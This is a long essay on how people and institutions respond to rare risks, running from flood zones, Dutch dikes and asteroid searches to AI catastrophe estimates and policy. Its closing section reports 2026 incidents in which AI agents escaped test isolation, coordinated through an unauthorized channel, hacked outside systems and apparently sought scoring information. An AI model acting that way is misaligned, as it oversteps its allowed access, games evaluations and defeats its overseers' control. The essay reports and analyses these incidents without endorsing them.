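An official cut-off is better than a private one in that people can read it, argue about it and change it, but it still divides a continuous risk into two categories. Suppose a flood would do $200,000 of damage to either of two houses, one with a 1.1% chance of flooding each year and the other with a 0.9% chance. Their expected losses are $2,200 and $1,800 a year, and their chances of flooding within 30 years are 28% and 24%. If both owners have federally backed mortgages, the first must buy flood insurance, while the second doesn't have to and sees her house mapped outside the danger zone.

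The federal flood programme has partly abandoned the 1% line. Falkson explains in *Surface Tension* that its newer pricing method estimates the risk of each property instead of treating the risk as if it began at 1%. But the duty to buy insurance still applies only inside the old boundary.

Mulder measured how much the flood-zone line affects what homeowners do. When FEMA redrew a map and a house moved into the zone, its owner learned that it was at high risk, but the insurance programme kept the premium at the lower rate for two years. A rise in purchases during that time therefore can't be a response to price. The share of these homes with flood insurance more than doubled compared with homes in the same postcodes that stayed outside the zone.

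Lenders required some of those owners to buy insurance, so Mulder also surveyed 2,167 homeowners in high-risk coastal areas and counted voluntary purchases separately. Owners outside the zone were about 14 percentage points less likely to buy insurance voluntarily than owners inside it whose homes faced a similar risk, even though insurance cost them 60% less. They also expected less flooding, now and in the future.

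The line also affects how houses are built. Inside the zone, raised houses cost less to insure, so builders have a reason to raise them. Outside it, premiums did not depend on height. Using more than 100,000 policies, Mulder found that insurance claims were 14% larger for homes recently added to the zone than for homes built inside it. Raising a finished house can cost over $100,000, so owners who later learn that their house is too low can rarely fix it cheaply.

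Mulder estimates that identifying about six million high-risk homes that are wrongly classified, and charging their owners accordingly, would be worth $138 billion to society. That figure depends on a model of how risk will grow and how owners will respond, so it's much less certain than the survey's finding that some owners treat the government's cut-off as their own.

### Dutch dikes

The Dutch standards in the table are between 12 and 100 times stricter than the American line, and the country has kept them for decades. It adopted them after a storm in February 1953 broke through the sea defences in the south-west and killed more than 1,800 people. Engineers had warned for years that the dikes were too low, and one of them, Johan van Veen, had worked on plans to close off the sea inlets, but the government adopted such a plan only after the flood.

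To choose the standard, the government's commission turned to the mathematician David van Dantzig, who treated it as a problem of minimizing total cost. A simplified version of his argument starts with the yearly chance p of a flood that overtops the dike. Raising the dike by a height X costs k per metre and reduces the chance to p₀·e^(−αX), where p₀ is the starting chance and α measures how much each metre helps. If a flood would do damage V, and the government discounts future losses at a rate δ a year, the total cost is

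kX + p₀·e^(−αX)·V/δ

The first term is the cost of building and the second is the present value of all expected future floods. The total is lowest where one more metre costs exactly as much as it saves, which gives

p = δk / (αV)

The acceptable probability of a flood therefore falls as the value of what the dike protects rises. Suppose raising the dike by a metre costs €50 million and cuts the chance of a flood tenfold, which makes α about 2.3, and the discount rate is 4%. The best standard is then about 1 in 1,150 a year if a flood would do €1 billion of damage, and about 1 in 11,500 if it would do €10 billion.

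This is also a cut-off, since the government doesn't pay to protect anyone against floods rarer than p, but it takes into account the size of the loss, which the threshold rule leaves out. A fixed threshold gives a village and a capital city the same protection. The actual Dutch standards ranged from 1 in 1,250 along the rivers to 1 in 10,000 for the coast around the largest cities. In 2017 the Netherlands replaced them with standards that use the chance of a flood instead of the chance of a given water level, and that also limit each resident's yearly risk of drowning.

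Dutch memory of the 1953 flood faded somewhat over seventy years, much as the effects of floods fade from American insurance records. An inspection in 2011 found that about a third of the country's main flood defences fell short of their legal standard. But the standard remained in law, so inspectors could measure the dikes against it, and public bodies had a duty to repair them.

### Searching for asteroids

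American spending on asteroid searches is harder to explain with the threshold rule, because no asteroid has killed a large number of people in recorded history. An asteroid a kilometre or more across hits the Earth roughly once every half a million years, so the annual probability is far below any p* that experiments or insurance records suggest.

The expected loss is still large. If such an impact killed a quarter of the world's 8 billion people, the average would be about 4,000 deaths a year. In 1998, NASA set out to find 90% of these asteroids within ten years, and reached that target a few years late. In 2005, Congress ordered it to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA missed that deadline, having found only about 40% of them. In 2022, it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to test whether people could deflect a dangerous one, and the impact changed the asteroid's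 orbit.

Vivid events helped NASA's search for dangerous asteroids win support. In 1994, astronomers watched the pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave marks as wide as the Earth. In 2013, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. NASA's yearly budget for finding asteroids then doubled to $40 million. So the programme may owe more to availability than to a calculation of expected deaths. Still, it began and survived without a disaster, which the theory of disaster myopia would not predict.

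The dikes and the asteroid search shared several features that the banks and TEPCO lacked. Scientists could estimate the probability from physical evidence, such as tide records, craters and orbits, and few people disputed it. The authorities knew what to do. Both programmes had a target in law or official policy and a permanent staff whose job was to meet it, and neither threatened a powerful business. If TEPCO had built a higher wall at Fukushima, it would have admitted that its plant was unsafe, and a bank that prepared for a crisis would have lost customers to a bank that didn't.

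Cost was a less consistent factor. The asteroid search was cheap by the standards of a government budget, but the Dutch spent decades and a considerable share of their national income on closing off the sea. They may have accepted the expense because over half the country can flood, so the dikes protected the taxpayers who funded them.

### Ignored risks that never struck

Most of what is known about organizations that ignored a warning comes from inquiries, which usually happen only after a disaster. If 100 companies each learned of a danger with a 0.2% yearly chance of striking and did nothing, about 94 of them would have suffered no harm after 30 years, and nobody would investigate them. Investigators would examine the other six, find the warning in their files, and ask why the managers ignored it. The same files might contain dozens of warnings about other dangers that never appeared,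 which the managers were right to set aside. Inquiries can therefore show in detail how an organization neglected a risk, but not how often organizations do so or how often it is a mistake.

Successful precautions are also hard to see. *Prevent Disastrous Decisions*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, contrasts the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed at least 2,259 people, with the good decisions that prevent accidents and go largely unnoticed. Many managers in the chemical industry may have taken the risk of an unlikely explosion seriously, but the only evidence would be equipment that didn't fail.

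Comparing how organizations prepare for rare disasters is fairer when the same event hits several of them. The 2011 tsunami also reached the Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi. Its operator, Tohoku Electric, had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea because its engineers had allowed for a larger tsunami, and all three reactors shut down safely. At Tokai, another operator had recently raised the wall around its seawater pumps, and enough pumps kept working to cool the reactor. These companies had the same regulator and faced a similar danger on the same coast, but they treated it very differently. Fukushima therefore shows that a well-informed company can ignore a rare disaster, but it is poor evidence that companies in general do.

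The hurricane studies avoid the selection problem because they include every company near the storm, whatever happened to it later. But they concern modest adjustments to cash and interest rates by companies that had just seen a disaster nearby, so they can't show what the same companies would do about a disaster nobody had yet seen.

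## Whether AI catastrophe estimates fall below the threshold

Stated probabilities of an AI catastrophe range from near zero to near certainty. Whether they fall below a threshold of concern depends on whose estimate one uses, what counts as a catastrophe and how many years the estimate covers.

### What people have estimated

The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. The question gave no time frame. According to the *FAQ* by AI Impacts, which ran the survey, other wordings also gave medians of 5%, except for one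 that gave 10%.

Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk doesn't regard this as an independent judgment, because the models probably learned from published surveys of experts. But someone who asks a chatbot about the risk will probably get a figure near 10%, and may not learn how much researchers disagree.

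Newer forecasts come with dates. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel answered questions in May and June 2026. It included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting contests. One question was how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

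| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI can match or surpass the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the public at 35%.

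*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each risk would have a catastrophic outcome by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming governments and companies took no new precautions, they put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average estimate was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. Even with what the study called pragmatic mitigations, the average was above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five.

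The Delphi figures are much higher than the forecasting panel's partly because they are for a much milder outcome. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage without threatening humanity's survival. The Delphi figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the forecasting panel's are medians.

Prominent people in the industry give larger numbers for worse outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover many outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction and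 others include less complete disasters.

Forecasters already disagreed widely before the recent surveys. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, and experts in the field put it at 12%. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

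The forecasting records of superforecasters and experts give little reason to prefer either group's estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions settled by mid-2025. Those questions were about the near future, so accuracy on them may be weak evidence of accuracy on forecasts for 2100.

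### The estimates as yearly risks

Most of the thresholds that researchers have measured are for yearly risks. A 5% chance by 2100, spread evenly over the remaining 74 years, is about 0.07% a year, or 1 in 1,440. If the 5% covered only the next ten years, the yearly chance would be about 0.5%, or 1 in 195. The same calculation for the other estimates gives a wide range:

| Estimate | Outcome | Yearly chance if spread evenly |
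| --- | --- | --- |
| 21.5% within five years (Delphi panel) | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | 1 in 21 |
| 20% by 2100 (concerned group) | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 330 |
| 10% by 2100 (2026 experts, rapid progress) | More than 10% of people die | 1 in 700 |
| 5%, if by 2100 (2023 researchers) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 1 in 1,440 |
| 2% by 2100 (2026 experts, slow progress) | More than 10% of people die | 1 in 3,700 |
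| 0.12% by 2100 (sceptical group) | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 62,000 |

The four middle estimates are above 1 in 10,000, the flood probability at which most of the Dutch homeowners offered to pay something for insurance, and below 1 in 100, the probability that defines the American special flood hazard area.

People may still not act on these estimates. If an AI catastrophe were like a flood, most people would say in a survey that they would pay something to avoid it. But most American homeowners with a 1% yearly flood risk don't buy insurance unless a lender requires it, and that risk is about 14 times as high as 1 in 1,440.

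Most people may not be able to tell the yearly figures apart. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman found that people would pay about the same to insure against a chemical accident whether its chance was 1 in 650 or 1 in 68,000. That range covers nearly every estimate in the table except the Delphi panel's. If people respond to AI risk in the same way, the concerned and sceptical groups' yearly figures could get much the same reaction when each is presented alone.

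People rarely hear the yearly figure, though. They hear "5%" or "10%", often with no date. Chaudhry and colleagues found that people respond strongly to the number they see and barely adjust for the period it covers, so 5% by 2100 may seem much bigger to them than the equivalent 1 in 1,440 per year.

The threshold rule also ignores the size of the loss, which matters more for AI catastrophe than for the loss of a house. A constant 1-in-1,440 yearly chance of losing all 8 billion people means about 5.5 million expected deaths a year, compared with about 4,000 from large asteroids. The sceptical group's 1 in 62,000 would mean about 130,000 a year if the catastrophe killed everyone. A person who accepts the lowest figure in the table still has reason to support some mitigation if she multiplies probability by loss, but not if she ignores risks below 1 in 10,000.

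### Why the comparison is rough

The risk of AI catastrophe depends on what people build and when, so it isn't independent from one year to the next, as a homeowner's flood risk roughly is. In the forecasting panel's rapid scenario, the median forecasts work out to a yearly chance of about 1 in 450 until the end of 2030 and about 1 in 930 after 2050. Someone who thinks the whole 5% falls in the next ten years would put the risk at about 0.5% a year for that decade and almost none afterwards.

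The same estimate can also reflect quite different beliefs. One researcher might say 5% because she expects a small, steady risk of accidents. Another might say 5% because he sees a 10% chance that humans cannot control very capable AI and, if so, a 50% chance of disaster. A year without disaster should reassure the first researcher only about that year, and should do little to reassure the second until very capable systems exist.

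The AI estimates are also judgments, whereas a flood probability comes from river records. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, which nobody has calibrated against real frequencies. They add that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line. When survey answers run from 0% to 70%, the median doesn't measure the risk in the way that 1 in 100 does for a mapped flood plain.

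### Reasons to expect that people will ignore a few percent

No AI catastrophe has happened, and people tend to learn about rare events by living through them. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that researchers and policymakers easily dismiss risks as speculative when they have never materialized, however large the true risk is. After an extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Surviving so far is weak evidence of safety, as ten years without a flood is for a homeowner.

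The history of flood insurance supports this argument, and so does banks' neglect of crises during long calms. The asteroid search is a counterexample, since governments paid for it without mass deaths prompting them to. An AI disaster well short of extinction could also give people experience of such harm. The forecasting panel's experts put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, and gave even odds that, if it comes by then, it will come by 2035. Together these estimates imply roughly a 31% chance by 2035. If people respond as they do to floods, their concern will jump and then fade over several years.

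Another reason is that few people feel worried about extinction. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use and 9% who named misinformation. Researchers were also more relaxed about AI than the public, with 9% saying that its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of British adults in 2023.

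The Dutch homeowners who worried less had higher thresholds, so a lack of worry could matter. But asking people for their top worry doesn't measure how many have a second one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

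Some of Field's other results look more like a threshold. Of the same experts, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better at science than the best human scientists, was "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The first view applies a threshold in years, so it could disappear quickly as AI improves, even if no one changed their mind about the odds of disaster. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. They may never have considered the danger, or they may have looked at the field and found it unconvincing.

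People may also discount a number that experts dispute. Field cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The opposing sides differed on forecasts and on cause and effect, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, but rarely on present facts. New facts about today's systems are therefore unlikely to end the dispute soon.

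Whether disagreement about a risk leads people to ignore it depends on their position. In Schade and colleagues' insurance experiment, people were more willing to pay for insurance when the odds were ambiguous, whereas TEPCO's managers responded to uncertain tsunami science by asking for another review. An individual can deal with doubt by paying a little extra, but a manager who would rather not spend the money can use it as a reason to wait, and so can AI companies and governments.

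The last reason is that people can't buy protection from an AI catastrophe. A homeowner who notices her flood risk can buy flood insurance, and the house hunters on Redfin could choose another house. Someone who takes a 5% chance of extinction seriously can donate, protest or vote, but none of these makes her noticeably safer. This also weakens the comparison with measured thresholds, because researchers inferred most of those thresholds from what people would pay to protect themselves. A person's threshold for writing to her representative may be much higher, or she may not have one.

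### Reasons to expect that they will respond

Human extinction is about as frightening as an outcome can be. If people treat it as Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants treated electric shocks, a 5% chance could worry them nearly as much as a 50% chance. However, the later experiment with real shocks gives little support for this. The evidence on dread of nuclear power is better, but extinction may not be as vivid as a reactor accident, because there are no pictures of it and people disagree about how it would happen.

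Most of the estimates are also above the level at which a majority in the Dutch experiment would pay something. The Delphi panel's five-year figures are above the flood line even after mitigation, since 5% in five years is about 1% a year. Still, judging by the refusals at 1% in the laboratory studies, a large minority would do nothing even about a risk above the typical threshold.

That minority might not matter much, because a small number of people make the important decisions about AI. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsible for reducing them. A few hundred officials and executives can spend a day considering one probability, which a homeowner won't do. The Dutch flood standards and the asteroid search both show that specialists with a legal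 or official target can keep working on a rare disaster for decades.

But the banks and TEPCO also had few decision-makers, who neglected the risk when preparing for it threatened their business. AI companies compete as banks did before 2008, so concentrated power does not ensure that anyone will use it to reduce the risk. Still, because so few people make the decisions, the average person's threshold is a poor guide to what happens.

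### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups, tell each group that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 20%, then ask whether they support specific measures and how much tax they would pay for them. If people have thresholds, support should stay low at the smaller figures and rise as the figure passes more people's p*. If they neglect probability, support should be about the same in all four groups. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, although new surveys on AI appear so often that one could easily have been missed.

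Related studies don't show how people respond to particular probabilities of AI disaster. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts by asking people to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and how far they agree that it needs regulation. The answers don't show whether someone thinks the chance of disaster is 1% or 30%. Field randomly assigned experts one of four readings about AI and compared their opinions before and after, but the readings differed in their arguments, not in a stated probability.

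*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closer, because it measured both a probability and a view about priorities. At Harvard in March 2026, 89 people answered questions before and after an event on AI existential risk. Their median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, while the share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%. Support had little room to grow because it started so high. The study also had no comparison group, and people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, as their initial median of 50% suggests when compared with the 5% given by the median researcher in 2023.

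The experiment would be cheap and would help show whether advocates gain anything by arguing over the exact probability. Until someone runs it, the evidence on how stated probabilities affect support for mitigation comes from studies of floods, seat belts and hypothetical insurance.

### Inaction without a threshold

People who do little about AI risk may not be treating it as zero. Growiec and Prettner argue that taking the risk of extinction seriously makes people less willing to invest in preventing it. In their model, humanity faces a constant chance M of extinction each year, and each person has a separate chance m of dying. A selfish person treats the two risks alike, multiplying the value of next year's consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m), her chance of living to enjoy it.

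Someone who cares about her descendants is different. If births replace deaths, so that the population stays constant, her family will enjoy next year's consumption even if she dies. The individual risk m then drops out, and she values a future in which consumption in year t is c_t at

Σ (1 − M)^t · u(c_t)

where u is the wellbeing that the consumption brings. Having children protects her legacy against her own death but not against extinction, so M remains. When she learns that M is higher than she thought, everything in the future becomes worth less to her, including the benefits of investing in safety.

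If the extinction risk is a few percent by 2100, this effect is too weak to explain much. A yearly risk of 0.07% cuts the value of a benefit 30 years away by about 2%. The paradox is strongest for people who have no other reason to prefer the present, as Growiec and Prettner assume in their model. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, such a person expects humanity to last about 1,000 more years, and halving the risk adds another 1,000. With a yearly risk of 1%, she expects about 100 more years and gains only another 100, so halving the risk is worth a tenth as much.

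Growiec and Prettner note that models of whole economies usually assume that people discount the future by about 5% a year. Discounting at that rate reverses the result. If life is equally good in every year that humanity survives, a person that impatient gains almost eight times as much from halving a 1% yearly risk as from halving a 0.1% yearly risk. The gain keeps growing until the yearly risk reaches about 7%, roughly a hundred times the yearly risk implied by a 5% chance by 2100.

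They also allow an exception for interventions that people believe will work, since reducing the risk makes the future worth more again. Their explanation is therefore strongest where people accept the danger and think nothing would help. It predicts that someone who has given up will respond to a convincing proposal, such as a line of safety research with good results. Under the threshold rule, someone whose estimate of the risk is below her threshold would never look at the proposal.

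*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) examines what a planner deciding for all of humanity would do. The planner would pay large amounts to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might refuse to develop the most advanced AI if the risk couldn't be reduced to zero. That refusal depends on extra wealth mattering less to people as they get richer. If wellbeing could grow without limit, the possible abundance could outweigh the danger, but the planner would still pay a good deal for safety.

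A planner and a private person can reach different decisions about the same risk because reducing it is a public good. Suppose a $10 billion research programme would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and a woman would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the median amount Sunstein's students offered for a cancer risk of that size. At that rate, the programme is worth $10,000 to her. But if she donates $100, she pays for a hundred-millionth of it, and the extra safety she gets is worth about a hundredth of a cent. She therefore has good reason to keep her money, even though she weighs the risk correctly, and also to vote for a tax that would fund the programme at about $30 per American.

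Support for a tax would therefore help distinguish the two explanations, since a voter who treats the risk as zero should oppose even a small tax. Companies face a similar problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that they do too little safety research because rivals also benefit from the results and because companies are racing each other for customers.

### Making AI companies insure

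Trout thinks insurance could correct some of this. Insurance normally makes people less careful, because someone else will pay for their mistakes. An insurer can more than offset this by charging riskier customers more, inspecting them, refusing to cover dangerous practices or funding safety research. Trout thinks insurers could help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers don't punish a company for these as they would for a faulty product, and because the psychological biases are strongest there.

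A company can neglect a catastrophe without misjudging its probability. Suppose it has $50 billion in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. If it also expects the government to rescue it, its expected loss is even lower. Homeowners with large mortgages are in a similar position.

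Compulsory insurance would turn the remote possibility into a yearly bill. At a 1% annual chance of ruin, insuring the company for $50 billion would cost at least $500 million a year. An executive who ignores the 1% chance would have trouble ignoring that bill, particularly since March and Shapira found that managers attend closely to performance targets.

Trout doesn't expect this market to develop by itself. He proposes requiring AI companies to insure against catastrophes, but not routine losses, and having a single specialist insurer provide the coverage, ideally one the companies own jointly. Joint ownership would give them a reason to monitor each other, since a disaster at one would cost them all. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone.

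Flood insurance offers some support for this proposal, because requiring cover has worked much better than offering it. But patchy enforcement has left many people under the mandate without enough cover. Setting the price is a larger difficulty, because an insurer with a few calm years of AI data could charge far too little for protection against the rarest losses, the mistake Haldane illustrated. And no policy can pay out after extinction, so insurance would reduce that risk only if the precautions against smaller AI disasters also prevent the largest one. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it didn't fund the research.

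### Guarding against overreaction

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, share Trout's interest in insurers, but more for their estimates than for their coverage. They start from the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They use a standard insurance model in which disasters arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size, so the expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. An analyst who estimates the rate only from the record will put it at zero for any disaster that has never happened, which makes the expected loss zero however large the damage would be. This has the same effect as a threshold, although the analyst may not intend to ignore any risk.

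One proposal for pricing more of the possible AI disasters is to have one team write detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The two groups would repeat this regularly. The precedent is the American terrorism insurance programme, which has required insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta.

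Carpenter and colleagues also worry about excessive pessimism, and think the process would help reduce it by making people attach a probability to a frightening story. A scenario with a 0.1% yearly chance of doing $2 trillion of damage has an expected cost of $2 billion a year. That is a large sum, but it doesn't justify spending as if the disaster were certain, as someone who neglects probability might do.

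Writing scenarios could cause the overreaction it is meant to prevent. Johnson and colleagues' participants valued flight insurance more when it named terrorism, and an underwriter who has just read a detailed account of an AI-designed virus may likewise overestimate its probability. Keeping the writers and underwriters independent, as Carpenter and colleagues advise, wouldn't stop this, because the underwriters still have to read the story. Combining the estimates would help more. If an underwriter gives each of 20 unrelated scenarios a 1% yearly chance, she implies an 18% chance that at least one will happen within a year and an 87% chance within ten. If she thinks those figures are too high, she has to lower some of her estimates.

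## How the public, companies and governments have responded to AI warnings

Research on floods, seat belts and bank crises suggests that AI warnings stated as probabilities should move few people, while vivid events should move many people for a short time. Governments and companies took some precautions before any AI disaster had happened, and several alarming incidents followed in the summer of 2026, so we can now compare both predictions with a short record.

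### Precautions taken before any disaster

The main measures that governments and AI companies had adopted by the end of 2025 were:

| Measure | Date | What it asks for | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company safety frameworks, starting with Anthropic's | From September 2023 | Stronger safeguards as a model's dangerous abilities grow | Voluntary |
| AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States | Announced October and November 2023 | Government testing of new models | Companies take part by agreement |
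| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Law in 2024, duties from August 2025 | Testing for and reducing large-scale risks, reporting serious incidents, securing the model | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
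| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Like the asteroid search, these measures address a kind of disaster that has never happened, so governments do sometimes act before a catastrophe. But the measures are mild. The American laws mostly require companies to describe what they do and report what goes wrong. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

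Some early precautions didn't last. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and later that year his administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

### Whether officials cited the odds

The EU and Californian laws give no probability of an AI catastrophe. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it identifies the most capable models mainly by the computing power used to train them. California's law covers any "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count as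 material, so companies have to decide for themselves.

The absence of a figure is weak evidence, because statutes on subjects other than floods rarely quote probabilities.

Officials' statements are more informative. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the British institute in October 2023. He acknowledged that some experts thought humans would never lose control of AI and told people not to lose sleep over the risk, but argued that the consequences would be serious enough to justify preparing. Someone following the threshold rule would have dismissed the risk as unlikely. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to how the bill chose which models to cover.

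The warning that spread furthest among officials was a one-sentence statement, with no probability attached, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published it in May 2023, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words in a speech that September, although official documents from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the harms of automated systems, thinks that talk of extinction helped the industry by drawing attention away from existing harms.

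The warnings reached lawmakers, probably because of who signed them and how bad the outcome would be. It's impossible to tell from the speeches whether Sunak would have acted differently if the experts had agreed that the risk was 0.1%, or 20%. Concern about hackers, biological weapons and misinformation also contributed to these measures, and might have led to much the same rules without any warnings of extinction.

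### Concern about extinction since 2023

In April 2023, a few weeks after thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the polling firm YouGov found that 46% of the Americans it polled were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was 43% in November (YouGov, 2023), fell to 36% by the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*), and was back at 43% in June 2025 (YouGov).

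In polls of about 1,000 people, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points, so the fall to 36% was probably real. Demand for flood insurance fades in a similar way after a flood. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes the same change in public conversation, as people stopped discussing the end of the world and started using AI to plan birthday parties. But the flood pattern doesn't explain why concern had recovered by mid-2025 without any AI disaster.

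The question also doesn't separate people who are "concerned" because they think extinction is likely from those who are concerned because it would be terrible, however unlikely it is.

Polls that ask about likelihood have a different problem, because many people seem to tick "somewhat likely" without having thought much about it. In April 2023, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% thought the same of an alien invasion. Android Central (2025) reported a poll from that October in which most Americans thought AI would probably destroy humanity one day, while 61% thought it would probably never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth of respondents must have agreed with both, though the two views don't strictly contradict each other.

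The poll most relevant to the threshold rule came just before the events of summer 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of all respondents, did not name AI.

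This looks like neglect, but people who call extinction likely can't be ignoring it because its probability falls below some threshold. Giving them a higher estimate wouldn't help to persuade them. Some may expect extinction in the distant future, or think that nothing they vote for would prevent it. Others may have answered casually. Voters could also name only two issues, so someone who chose prices and health care had no room to add AI.

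### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well the agents could hack. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to be looking for information about how OpenAI would score the test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the developers hadn't detected the attack.

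Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and, between 30 July and 9 September, disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta disclosed a similar break-in.

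Nobody died in these incidents, and the damage was far below the level that California's law calls catastrophic, but they could make an abstract danger easier to picture. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covered the first of them in early August, alongside two open letters. In one letter, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development.

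Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). His post on the social network X received more than 100 million views within days.

Similar earlier warnings reached far fewer people, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, in which he complained that the company had put products ahead of safety, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, which drew about 1 million views in two days.

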